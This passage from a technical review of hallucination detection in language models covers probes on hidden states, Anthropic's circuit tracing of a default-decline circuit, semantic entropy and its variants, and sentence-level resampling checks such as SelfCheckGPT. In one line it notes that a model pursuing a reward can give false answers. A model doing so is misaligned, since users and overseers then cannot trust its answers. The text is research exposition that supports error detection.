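Sampling several answers helped only a little. Cheang and colleagues drew five answers at a temperature of 0.7 for 200 prompts in each category and scored how well they agreed. On both models, the AUROC was 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.62 for associated ones. Wrong answers that come from a strong association tend to recur across samples. An AUROC of 0.62 is still better than that of answer probability, so disagreement between samples carries some information that the probability of a single answer does not.

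A last experiment tested whether LLaMA could be trained to refuse when it would otherwise be wrong. The training set paired 1,000 prompts that had led to unassociated hallucinations with refusals, and 1,000 prompts that the model had answered correctly with its original answers. On new prompts, the trained model refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations before training, 28% of those that had led to associated ones and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It was therefore no more likely to refuse prompts that had led to associated hallucinations than prompts it had answered correctly. When trained on associated hallucinations instead, the model refused only 33% of prompts that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones.

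### How much of the result comes from the labels

Part of this pattern follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. They classed an error as an associated hallucination if blocking attention from the subject strongly affected the model's output, so their later measurements were bound to show a strong flow of attention for these errors. They acknowledge this, and treat two other interventions as independent evidence. One corrupts the hidden states at the subject's tokens, and the other those at the last token. Both affected the prediction to a similar degree for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and less for unassociated hallucinations.

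The intervention on the subject's tokens is less independent of the labels than it looks, because those tokens can influence the prediction only through attention. If an answer changes a lot when attention to them is cut off, it will usually change when their contents are corrupted too. The last-token intervention is more independent of the labels, but it shows only that the same position matters for true and false answers. The information there could still differ.

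The size of the hidden states at the name gives some support beyond the labels themselves. It was about the same for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations in LLaMA's middle layers. Earlier research had linked larger hidden states to entities that appear more often in training text.

Detection scores are the best evidence for the argument, because the labels don't rule out a separate sign of truth in the hidden states. A right answer and a wrong one can depend equally on the subject and still differ in some other way that a probe could learn. Given 1,000 examples of each, the probes learned only a little. The last-token probe's AUROC on LLaMA was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

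Another of the paper's measurements is the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each point lies to its own group and to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. For LLaMA's last-token states, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated hallucinations, but 0.002 between correct answers and associated hallucinations. The second value means that the two groups don't form separate clusters when every dimension counts equally. They could still differ along a single direction, which is what a probe looks for.

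### Obscure people and famous ones

Every subject came from Wikidata, so the errors that were easy to detect in this experiment were about obscure real people. A model may also have little to recall about a made-up name, but the experiment does not show how these detectors would handle invented entities.

It is also unclear how much the probes detect beyond a subject's obscurity. On LLaMA, page views alone separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. Most of the unassociated hallucinations concern obscure people, while many of the correct answers concern well-known ones, so a probe could score highly just by detecting obscurity. When Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers with associated hallucinations, fame no longer helped, because both groups concern mostly popular subjects. The sharp drop in AUROC suggests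 that the probes had relied heavily on familiarity, and that their scores on unassociated hallucinations might fall if every subject were equally famous.

Even among well-known people, most of LLaMA's errors were unassociated hallucinations. A model may have learned a great deal about an actor but nothing about the actor's mother. In the most popular of the three groups of subjects, 52% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated hallucinations. Associated hallucinations, which are hard to detect, therefore made up about 29% of the errors in this group, compared with about 1% in the least popular group.

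Cheang and colleagues argue that associated hallucinations may make up a substantial share of errors in everyday use, because people often ask about popular subjects. The 29% figure supports this for four family and birth-date relations and one small model. The figure could be higher for relations such as a celebrity's home town, which have many plausible wrong answers, and larger models may make fewer errors of either kind. The detection scores pooled all levels of popularity, so they do not show whether a detector would catch unassociated errors about famous people as easily as those about obscure people.

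### Why a chat model does not decline

A chat model that recalls a wrong answer might still decline to give it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this step can go wrong in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. Anthropic's researchers traced how internal features influenced one another and the model's reply, and found a circuit that is active by default and pushes the model to respond that it has too little information. When a question concerns a familiar entity, features for known entities suppress this circuit and the model answers.

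A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates the known-entity features, so the model answers it. The model declines by default when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it does not recognise. Artificially activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model claim quite consistently that he plays chess.

This switch responds largely to the name, but a correct answer requires a particular fact. If the model recognises the name but lacks the fact, the known-entity features can still suppress the default refusal, and the model then produces something plausible. For example, when asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The known-entity features were active for Karpathy's name, though more weakly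 than for Jordan's, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. When asked the same question about a less prominent researcher, the model declined without any intervention.

The Karpathy error looks like an associated hallucination, since both the man and the paper have strong links to deep learning. The circuit can explain how such an error reaches the user, and recall explains why it resembles a correct answer internally. Cheang and colleagues studied the recall part, in models that lacked the chat training that produces the habit of declining.

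Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuit behind a prompt of tens of words. The traced examples show that the misfire can happen, but they are too few to establish how often it does. The interventions also had to be strong compared with the features' natural activity, and turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

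Recognition and accuracy may also be separate in another model. The informal post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the model confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing its entity-recognition features altered its behaviour as usual, even though the fact was wrong.

### Do hidden states carry more than familiarity?

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, investigated where probes get their information. They used four sets of factual questions and 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two reasoning models. The probes read hidden states at or next to the model's answer. For each answer, they blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", and checked whether the probe's classification changed. They called the case question-anchored if it changed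 and answer-anchored if it did not.

Question-anchored cases involved more popular entities, and the models answered them correctly more often. Answer-anchored cases more often involved obscure entities. In these cases, the probe's output barely changed when the researchers removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone, so the probe must have been using something in the answer's wording.

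The question-anchored cases are compatible with the idea that probes mostly detect familiarity. On well-known subjects, the verdict depends on information that passes from the question to the answer, so it can change when the question's key words are blocked. But blocking those words also hides how familiar the subject is, which could change the verdict of a probe that measured only familiarity.

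In another, more direct test, Luo, Peng and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly, replaced the subject with one from a different question and kept the answer. The probe's prediction changed much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and more often than when they replaced random words. This suggests that the probe responds to how well the answer fits the subject, since "Columbia" is no longer correct when another state replaces "South Carolina". But some of the effect could come from replacing a famous subject with an obscure one.

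Even if fit explains the whole effect, the experiment does not show whether a probe can catch the hardest errors, which are false answers strongly associated with their subject, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace. An answer borrowed from another question will usually have no strong link to its new subject. The swap therefore creates errors much like unassociated hallucinations, which Cheang and colleagues would also expect a probe to catch.

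Distinguishing the two pathways has led to better detectors. One predicts which pathway applies and adjusts the attention between answer and question before the probe reads the hidden state. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on the Wikidata questions of Mallen and colleagues, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. These scores combine all errors, so the improvement could come entirely from errors that are easier to detect.

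### Ranking rival answers to the same question

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, rule out familiarity with the subject more cleanly by comparing different answers to a single question. They pair every correct answer with every wrong one and measure knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its hidden states. Both answers in each pair are about the same subject, so the subject's familiarity can't favour the correct one. If the probe achieves a higher K than any score based on output probabilities, Gekhman and colleagues say the model has hidden knowledge.

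The researchers tested three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from each model and included its most likely answer. They used another model to label which answers were correct, and added the correct answer if the tested model had never produced it. The probe's training pairs came mostly from questions the model could already answer, so that its hidden states would probably encode which answers were right.

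The probe beat the best of three output-based scores for every model and every relation, by an average of 40%. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For Llama, asking the model whether an answer was true and reading the probability of "True" did almost as well as the probe.

One example resembles the Obama and Chicago case. The question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. Yet the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, including "BMW". Gemma's hidden states evidently held information that could correct the association with BMW, even though its output favored "BMW".

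For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never generated the correct answer, even though the probe of its hidden states ranked that answer above every wrong one.

This is the strongest evidence here against the view that hidden states reveal only familiarity. But a detector must judge a single answer, which is harder than ranking several answers to the same question. In the Volvo example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a 47% chance of being correct, "Volvo" 8% and "BMW" 2%. This order is perfect, so K is 1, but a detector that flagged every answer below 50% would have flagged both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo". Scores can also be higher overall for some questions than for others, so a threshold that works for questions about buses may fail for questions about spouses.

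The probe was also not very good at selecting correct answers. On average, the models' most likely answers were right 21% of the time. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%, although the samples included a correct answer for 44% of the questions. So for about one question in five, the probe scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

The wrong answers in these pairs also don't have to be strongly associated with the subject. K rises whenever the probe ranks the correct answer above a weak candidate, and a model asked for 1,000 answers will produce many weak candidates. Gekhman and colleagues did not sort the errors by how much they depend on the subject, so their result does not directly contradict the low scores that Cheang and colleagues found.

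### A test that would decide between the views

The two sets of results may be compatible. Cheang and colleagues compared correct answers about some people with wrong answers about others, and they applied their subject probe before the model had written any answer. Gekhman and colleagues used the question and answer together, and they compared only answers to the same question. Information that is clear in the second setting could be missing or hard to use in the first.

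A decisive test would have to keep the subject, the answer and the link between them constant while changing only whether the claim is true. Four sentences about Obama come close:

| | Obama was born in | Obama taught law in |
|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | True | False |
| Chicago | False | True |

Each city appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one, always with the same person. Information that Obama is a familiar name or has ties to Chicago would not help a probe separate the true sentences from the false ones, so the probe would have to use the particular relation between the person and the place.

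The probe should read the hidden state after the city, and its training examples should involve other people and preferably other relations, so that it can't memorise the answers. A high AUROC across many such sets, with one threshold for all of them, would show that hidden states distinguish true claims from merely associated ones. A score near 0.5 would suggest that they mainly reflect association. A detector also has to work on the mistakes that models make, not only on sentences written for a test. Researchers could take those mistakes from the answers that Luo, Peng and colleagues studied, sort them with the attention-blocking method and score the probes on associated hallucinations alone.

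Even a probe with a perfect score on these sentences could not be relied on to detect false claims in general. The Volvo case was recoverable because Gemma had learned enough about the bus to favour the right manufacturer. If a model has learned a false claim as firmly as a true one, perhaps because its training text repeats the false claim, its hidden states may not differ in any way that distinguishes the two.

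## How does semantic entropy work, and what did its first tests show?

A model that has no firm answer to a question, whether right or wrong, tends to give different answers on different runs. Semantic entropy measures how much those answers differ in meaning. It requires no labelled examples of true and false statements, and one version requires only the text of the answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the measure in *Semantic Uncertainty* because the usual way of computing a model's uncertainty mixes uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording.

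### Wordings and meanings

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If outcome i has the probability pᵢ, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

This formula treats every string of words as a separate outcome when applied directly to a model's answers. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the problem with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose one model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. A second model answers "Paris" with 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats for both, although the second model names Paris with a total probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris" before computing the entropy lowers the second model's entropy to 0.33 nats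 and leaves the first model's unchanged.

### From ten samples to one number

There are far too many possible answers to list, so a program samples them by asking the model the same question several times, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.

The program then groups answers that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, meaning that neither can be true unless the other is. "Obama was born in Honolulu" entails "Obama was born in Hawaii", but not the reverse, so the program puts them in different groups. A second model, trained or prompted to recognise entailment, makes the comparisons. Its input includes the question as well as the answers, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. To save time, the program compares each new answer with only the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

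The last step is to estimate the probability P(C) of each group C and compute

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, give two ways to estimate P(C). The count-based version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of samples in each group. If ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1, then

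H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

| How ten samples divide | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| One group of 10 | 0 |
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Five groups of 2 | 1.61 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

The likelihood-weighted version also uses the probability that the model gave each sampled answer. It adds these probabilities within each group, then divides by the total so that the groups sum to 1. Suppose three samples are "Honolulu" with a probability of 0.30, "Honolulu, Hawaii" with 0.20 and "Chicago" with 0.10, and the program groups the first two. The group totals are 0.50 and 0.10, which become 0.83 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.45. Counting samples instead would give 0.67 and 0.33, for an entropy of 0.64.

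An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities. For an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, this gives 0.5 instead of 0.06. They acknowledge that the adjustment has little theoretical justification, though it has worked well in practice.

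In its final step, the 2023 paper averaged −log P(C) over the groups with equal weight, whereas the *Nature* version weights each group by its probability, as the definition requires. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the equal-weight average is 1.20, while the definition gives 0.33. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticises the original method for lacking a proper theoretical basis.

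The count-based version works with models whose developers don't release token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the weighted version. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, uses the weighted version but gives every sample equal weight when the probabilities are missing or invalid.

### A guessed birthplace and a repeated one

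Suppose a model has almost no information about Brenda Johnston and, when asked ten times where she was born, names five different cities twice each. The semantic entropy is 1.61, so a detector with a threshold of 1 would flag the answer. The disagreement alone shows that the model is guessing, so the detector can work without her real birthplace.

Suppose a model asked where Barack Obama was born answers "Chicago" all ten times. The semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it had answered "Honolulu" ten times, so no threshold can separate the two cases. The false answer even has lower entropy than a correct one that the model gives only seven times out of ten. Associated hallucinations tend to recur in this way.

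The score also applies to the question, not to any one answer. If seven sampled answers are Honolulu, two are Chicago and one is New York, the entropy is 0.80 whichever of the three the user sees. A high score indicates that the model is unsure, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

### The 2023 experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta that is now several generations old, using versions with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from CoQA, in which the model answers from a supplied passage, and about 8,000 from TriviaQA, in which it answers from memory. They sampled ten answers per question because they found that more brought no significant improvement. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer.

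With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for length-adjusted entropy over word strings. The improvement was modest, and on CoQA it nearly disappeared when only exact matches counted as correct.

The number of groups alone helped predict whether an answer was wrong. On TriviaQA, ten samples formed an average of 3.9 groups when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Using the number of groups as the score gave an AUROC of 0.79, so most of semantic entropy's predictive power on this dataset came from how many different answers the model gave. On CoQA, the number of groups gave an AUROC of only 0.66, and including the probabilities helped more than it did on TriviaQA.

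The best results came at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and only 61% of 100 manually checked grouping decisions were correct, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

### The 2024 experiments

Farquhar and colleagues extended the tests to chat models and full-sentence answers. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five datasets. TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open cover trivia and general knowledge, BioASQ covers the life sciences, and SVAMP consists of elementary arithmetic word problems. Some of the datasets come with supporting passages, which the researchers withheld because the models made too few errors when given text containing the answer.

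For each question, a model wrote one answer at a temperature of 0.1, and GPT-4 graded it against the reference answer. The model then wrote ten more at a temperature of 1 for the entropy calculation, and GPT-3.5 judged which ones entailed each other. The table shows the AUROC for predicting whether the first answer was wrong, averaged over all 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
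|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Variation in meaning across ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The probability the model gives to its answer being true, after seeing the sampled alternatives | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Variation across word strings, adjusted for length | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A probe on the model's final hidden state, trained on graded answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might catch up in very capable models. Embedding regression did worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no training data, which is a practical advantage for questions unlike any that researchers have labelled.

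Farquhar and colleagues also measure how much accuracy improves when a system refuses to answer the most suspect questions. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and 15 of the 20 answers with the highest entropy are wrong. Rejecting those 20 leaves 55 right answers out of 80, which raises accuracy from 60% to 69%. They compute this accuracy at every rejection rate and summarise it as the area under the curve. Averaged over the datasets, semantic entropy had a larger area than all three baselines. Unlike AUROC, this measure also rises when the model itself is more accurate, so it can't be used to compare detectors tested on different models.

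### Checking a biography claim by claim

A paragraph contains many claims, and two versions of it rarely cover the same ones. Sampling a biography's next sentence again might produce a remark about the person's family the first time and one about their career the second. Those sentences differ in meaning even if the model knows both facts perfectly well. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this problem by turning each claim back into questions:

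1. A language model splits the biography into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. A program computes the count-based semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

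For example, the claim "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" could lead to the question "In which city was Brenda Johnston born?" If the new answers are Portland, Denver and Boise, the original claim and the three answers form groups of 2, 1 and 1, with an entropy of 1.04. A question about the wrong detail can hide this disagreement. If a second question asks only for her nationality and all four items agree, its score of 0 halves the average to 0.52. Farquhar and colleagues name question writing as the procedure's main source of errors.

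The researchers tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. They found that 45 of the 150 claims in the biographies were false. GPT-4 sometimes declined to answer the follow-up questions, so the program assigned the maximum entropy whenever more than half the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear".

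Semantic entropy detected the false claims better than a version of P(True) and better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also left the most accurate set of claims when no more than about 20% were rejected. Beyond that point, P(True) was slightly ahead. This matters because 30% of the claims were false, so even a perfect detector that rejected only 20% would leave 15 false claims among the remaining 120. The test was small, and claims about the same person may be right or wrong together. Semantic entropy required 18 new answers for every claim, or 2,700 in all.

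### What the method is meant to detect

Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect one kind of hallucination, which they call confabulation. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model given the same question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug, sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

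The paper explicitly excludes three other sources of error: a common misconception in the training data, which can make a model consistently wrong; the pursuit of a reward, which can lead it to give false answers; and systematic failures of reasoning or generalisation. These exclusions cover a model that always says Obama was born in Chicago and one that always reasons that a 20% rise cancels a 20% cut. The paper also says that the method does not guarantee factuality.

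The experiments counted every wrong answer, without separating confabulations from other errors. Farquhar and colleagues therefore regard their scores as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because embedding regression scored lower than semantic entropy even though it can in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference is weak, since the regression had only a few hundred training examples per dataset and may have scored low because it was poorly trained. Obeso and colleagues' probes, which had far more labelled data, later beat semantic entropy by a wide margin on Llama-3.3-70B.

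Later descriptions often omit that the method is meant to detect only arbitrary errors. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark, interprets low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* presents the method as a general way to flag likely hallucinations, "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". Answers that agree are more likely to be right on average. But if a model has learned an outdated drug dose and repeats it in every sample, semantic entropy will be as low as possible and the gate will let the dose through.

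### Where the grouping goes wrong

The accuracy of semantic entropy depends on how well the answers are grouped. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 grouping decisions by hand for each of their datasets and found about 93% correct on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Their entailment model sometimes treated answers as equivalent when they differed slightly in meaning. The program compares each new answer with only one member of each group, so such mistakes can make the result depend on the order of the answers.

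Answers can also differ in detail without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some sampled answers gave 1998 while others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. Entropy over word strings happened to get this case right.

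Relaxing the rule creates the opposite problem, because a vague answer can bring contradictory answers into the same group. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues matched two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under that rule, "Illinois" matches both "Chicago" and "Springfield", which contradict each other. If "Illinois" comes first and the program compares later answers only with it, all three end up in one group and the entropy is 0. If "Chicago" comes first, "Springfield" starts a second group.

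Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, found two bugs in the code that Farquhar and colleagues released. The first occasionally put identical answers into different groups, because the entailment model did not always classify a sentence as entailing itself. The second left out the probability of the token that ends an answer, so the probabilities of the sampled answers could add up to more than 1.

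Even perfect grouping can't recover meanings that never appear in the sample. A meaning with a probability of 10% is missing from ten samples about 35% of the time, and count-based entropy then assigns it zero probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how much is missing from the number of groups that contain a single answer. If ten answers form groups of 7, 2 and 1, one answer in ten is alone in its group, so the observed groups cover an estimated 90% of the probability. The estimated number of meanings is then 3/0.9, or about 3.3. This correction fails when all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated coverage is 0, and the paper proposes a hybrid estimate for such cases.

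More samples will not help if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may do this even when they are uncertain. Their semantic entropy is then low for reasons unrelated to what they know.

### Predicting the entropy from a hidden state

Using ten samples requires generating ten extra answers per question and comparing up to 45 pairs of them, each in both directions. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, estimate that this takes five to ten times as much computation as answering normally. They instead train a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single hidden state, so the sampling is needed only during training.

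For each training question, the model writes its most likely answer, and a program stores the hidden state at the end of that answer. The program then samples ten answers, computes their count-based semantic entropy and labels it high or low, using the cutoff that makes the scores within each class as similar as possible. A linear probe learns to predict the label from the hidden state. The training questions don't need reference answers because no one has to check whether the model's answers are true.

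Kossen and colleagues tested these probes on models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families, using the same question datasets as the *Nature* paper except for SVAMP. The probes separated high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, and did almost as well when given the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had generated any text. Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, which contains many yes-or-no questions. These allow few different answers, so a probe could score well simply by recognising the type of question.

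Another experiment gives better evidence that the probes track uncertainty. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, even though the probe had not been trained on questions with passages.

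Semantic entropy probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. On new datasets they did better, by an average of 2 to 11 points of AUROC on a scale of 100, depending on the model and answer length. One possible reason is that a correctness probe learns which topics a model often gets wrong in one dataset, while uncertainty looks similar across datasets. Full sampling still did better than both kinds of probe. Semantic entropy probes also share a weakness of their training labels, because a false answer that the model repeats ten times is labeled as low entropy.

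### Getting more from fewer samples

Ciosek and colleagues at Spotify kept the sampling but tried to learn more from each answer. Count-based entropy is always 0 after one sample, and also after two that agree. A model that chooses between two answers at random will give the same answer twice half the time, so a score of 0 after one or two samples is weak evidence that the model is certain.

Their Bayesian method begins with a belief about how likely each meaning is and updates it with every sample. If K meanings are possible, cⱼ is the number of samples with meaning j, N is the total number of samples and α sets the strength of the initial belief, the expected entropy is

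E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σⱼ [(cⱼ + α)/(N + Kα)] ψ(cⱼ + α + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like a logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, a single sample gives an expected entropy of 0.50. Two matching samples lower it to 0.46, and ten lower it to 0.25. The estimate falls as evidence of agreement accumulates, whereas the count-based figure is 0 throughout.

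The full method also uses a small set of training questions to estimate how many meanings the answers to a question are likely to have. It treats each answer's probability as a lower limit on the probability of its meaning, so if the model gives the exact string "Honolulu" a probability of 0.6, that meaning must have a probability of at least 0.6. The system can then keep sampling until the estimate is precise enough, which takes fewer samples for easy questions than for hard ones.

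Ciosek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-24B with four of the datasets from the *Nature* paper. On average, it needed 41% fewer samples than the earlier estimators to reach the same AUROC. The table shows results on TriviaQA with a fixed number of samples per question.

| Samples | Llama-3.2-3B, Bayesian | Llama-3.2-3B, count-based | Mistral-Small-24B, Bayesian | Mistral-Small-24B, count-based |
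|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian method helps most with the first few samples, and by five samples the two methods perform similarly. With one sample, there are no other answers to compare, so the Bayesian score depends on the answer's probability and the initial belief. For Mistral, using the probability of a single low-temperature answer as the score gave an AUROC of 0.67, better than the one-sample Bayesian estimate. A better estimate of semantic entropy also can't help detect an error that the model repeats across samples, because the true entropy is then close to 0.

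### Later variants

Several newer methods change how answers are compared or how the entropy is estimated. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) applies semantic entropy to multiple-choice questions, where answers are grouped by the chosen letter, so no entailment model is needed. It adds a standard correction for small samples, (k − 1)/2n for k groups and n samples. For ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1, this would raise the score from 0.80 to 0.90. The paper also describes two extensions for free text, kernel language entropy and a nearest-neighbour estimator called SNNE, which use degrees of similarity between answers instead of strict groups.

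*BEACON* (2026) uses semantic entropy as one of 31 features in a detector, alongside others such as whether answers stay stable when the question is rephrased. On its benchmark, semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.60, well below the 0.79 in the *Nature* paper, while the combined detector reached 0.82 in its best run. The comparison comes from the developers of the rival detector and uses different questions from the *Nature* paper, so the lower score can't be attributed to newer models alone.

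## How are repeated samples used to check the claims in a long answer?

Semantic entropy gives one score per question, which is enough when the answer is a single name or date. But a biography might contain twenty true claims and three false ones, and a reader who saw only a high score would still have to find the false ones. The entropy could also reach its maximum even if every claim were true, because ten sampled biographies of the same person would each include different details.

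Detectors for long answers therefore score smaller pieces. They generate more answers to the same prompt, called resamples, and compare each piece of the original answer with them. The designer must decide how large to make the pieces and how to count a resample that doesn't mention a piece.

### Sentences, claims or entities

One ChatGPT biography contains the sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", which has the right date but the wrong place. A sentence-level detector has to flag or pass the whole sentence. A claim-level detector separates the date from the place and can flag only the place. An entity-level detector marks the words "Ramos Mejia", so an editor can see exactly what to change. But some false claims contain no wrong entity. If a model writes that one musician was born before another and the order is wrong, both names are real and the error is in the word "before".

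Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, write each claim as a triple, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A language model lists the entities and relations in the original answer, then uses the same lists to extract triples from every resample. This makes it less likely that one fact will appear under two different wordings. The simplest score for a fact f is

score(f) = 1 − (resamples that contain f) / (all resamples)

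A sentence's score is then the mean or maximum of its facts' scores. If the birth date above scores 0.1 and the birthplace 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the maximum is 0.9.

At the sentence level, this method detected errors about as well as the leading alternatives. Giving a model the list of suspect facts increased the factual content of its corrected text by 35.5% over a baseline, while giving it whole suspect sentences increased it by 10.6%.

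### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which scores each sentence using only the text of the answers. For the test, GPT-3 wrote biographies of 238 people with Wikipedia pages, plus twenty resamples of each. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences in the original biographies accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% wholly wrong. A sentence-level score can't separate the true and false parts of the partly wrong sentences.

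The method has five variants, which differ in how they compare a sentence with the resamples. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the detector's average precision as its threshold is lowered to catch more errors. Flagging sentences at random would give a score equal to the fraction of sentences in the test set that contain errors.

| Variant | Basis of the comparison | All false sentences | Wholly false sentences in mixed biographies |
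|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | Similarity to the closest sentence in each resample | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Question answering | Whether the resamples give the same answers to questions about the sentence | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| Unigram | How rare the sentence's rarest word is across the texts | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Entailment | Whether each resample contradicts the sentence, according to an entailment model | 0.93 | 0.45 |
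| Prompt | Whether each resample supports the sentence, according to a language model | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | No resamples | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Random flagging | None | 0.73 | 0.30 |

The best variants beat GPT-3's own token probabilities, but 0.93 is less impressive given that random flagging scores 0.73. The last column excludes 32 biographies that were entirely wrong. A detector can do well on those by picking up that GPT-3 lacked information about the person, without distinguishing one sentence from another. On the remaining biographies, even the Prompt variant scored only 0.53. The drop is partly due to a stricter target, since this test counts partly wrong sentences as acceptable. GPT-3 is also very outdated, and newer models may produce fewer wholly invented biographies and more that mix true and false claims.

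### When a resample does not mention the claim

Suppose a biography includes the claim "Brenda Johnston moved to Denver in 1994", and a program draws five resamples:

1. She moved to Denver in 1994.
2. The text covers only her career.
3. She left for Denver in 1994.
4. She lived in Portland all her life.
5. The text covers only her family.

Two resamples support the claim, one contradicts it and two are silent. The score depends heavily on how the program counts the silent ones.

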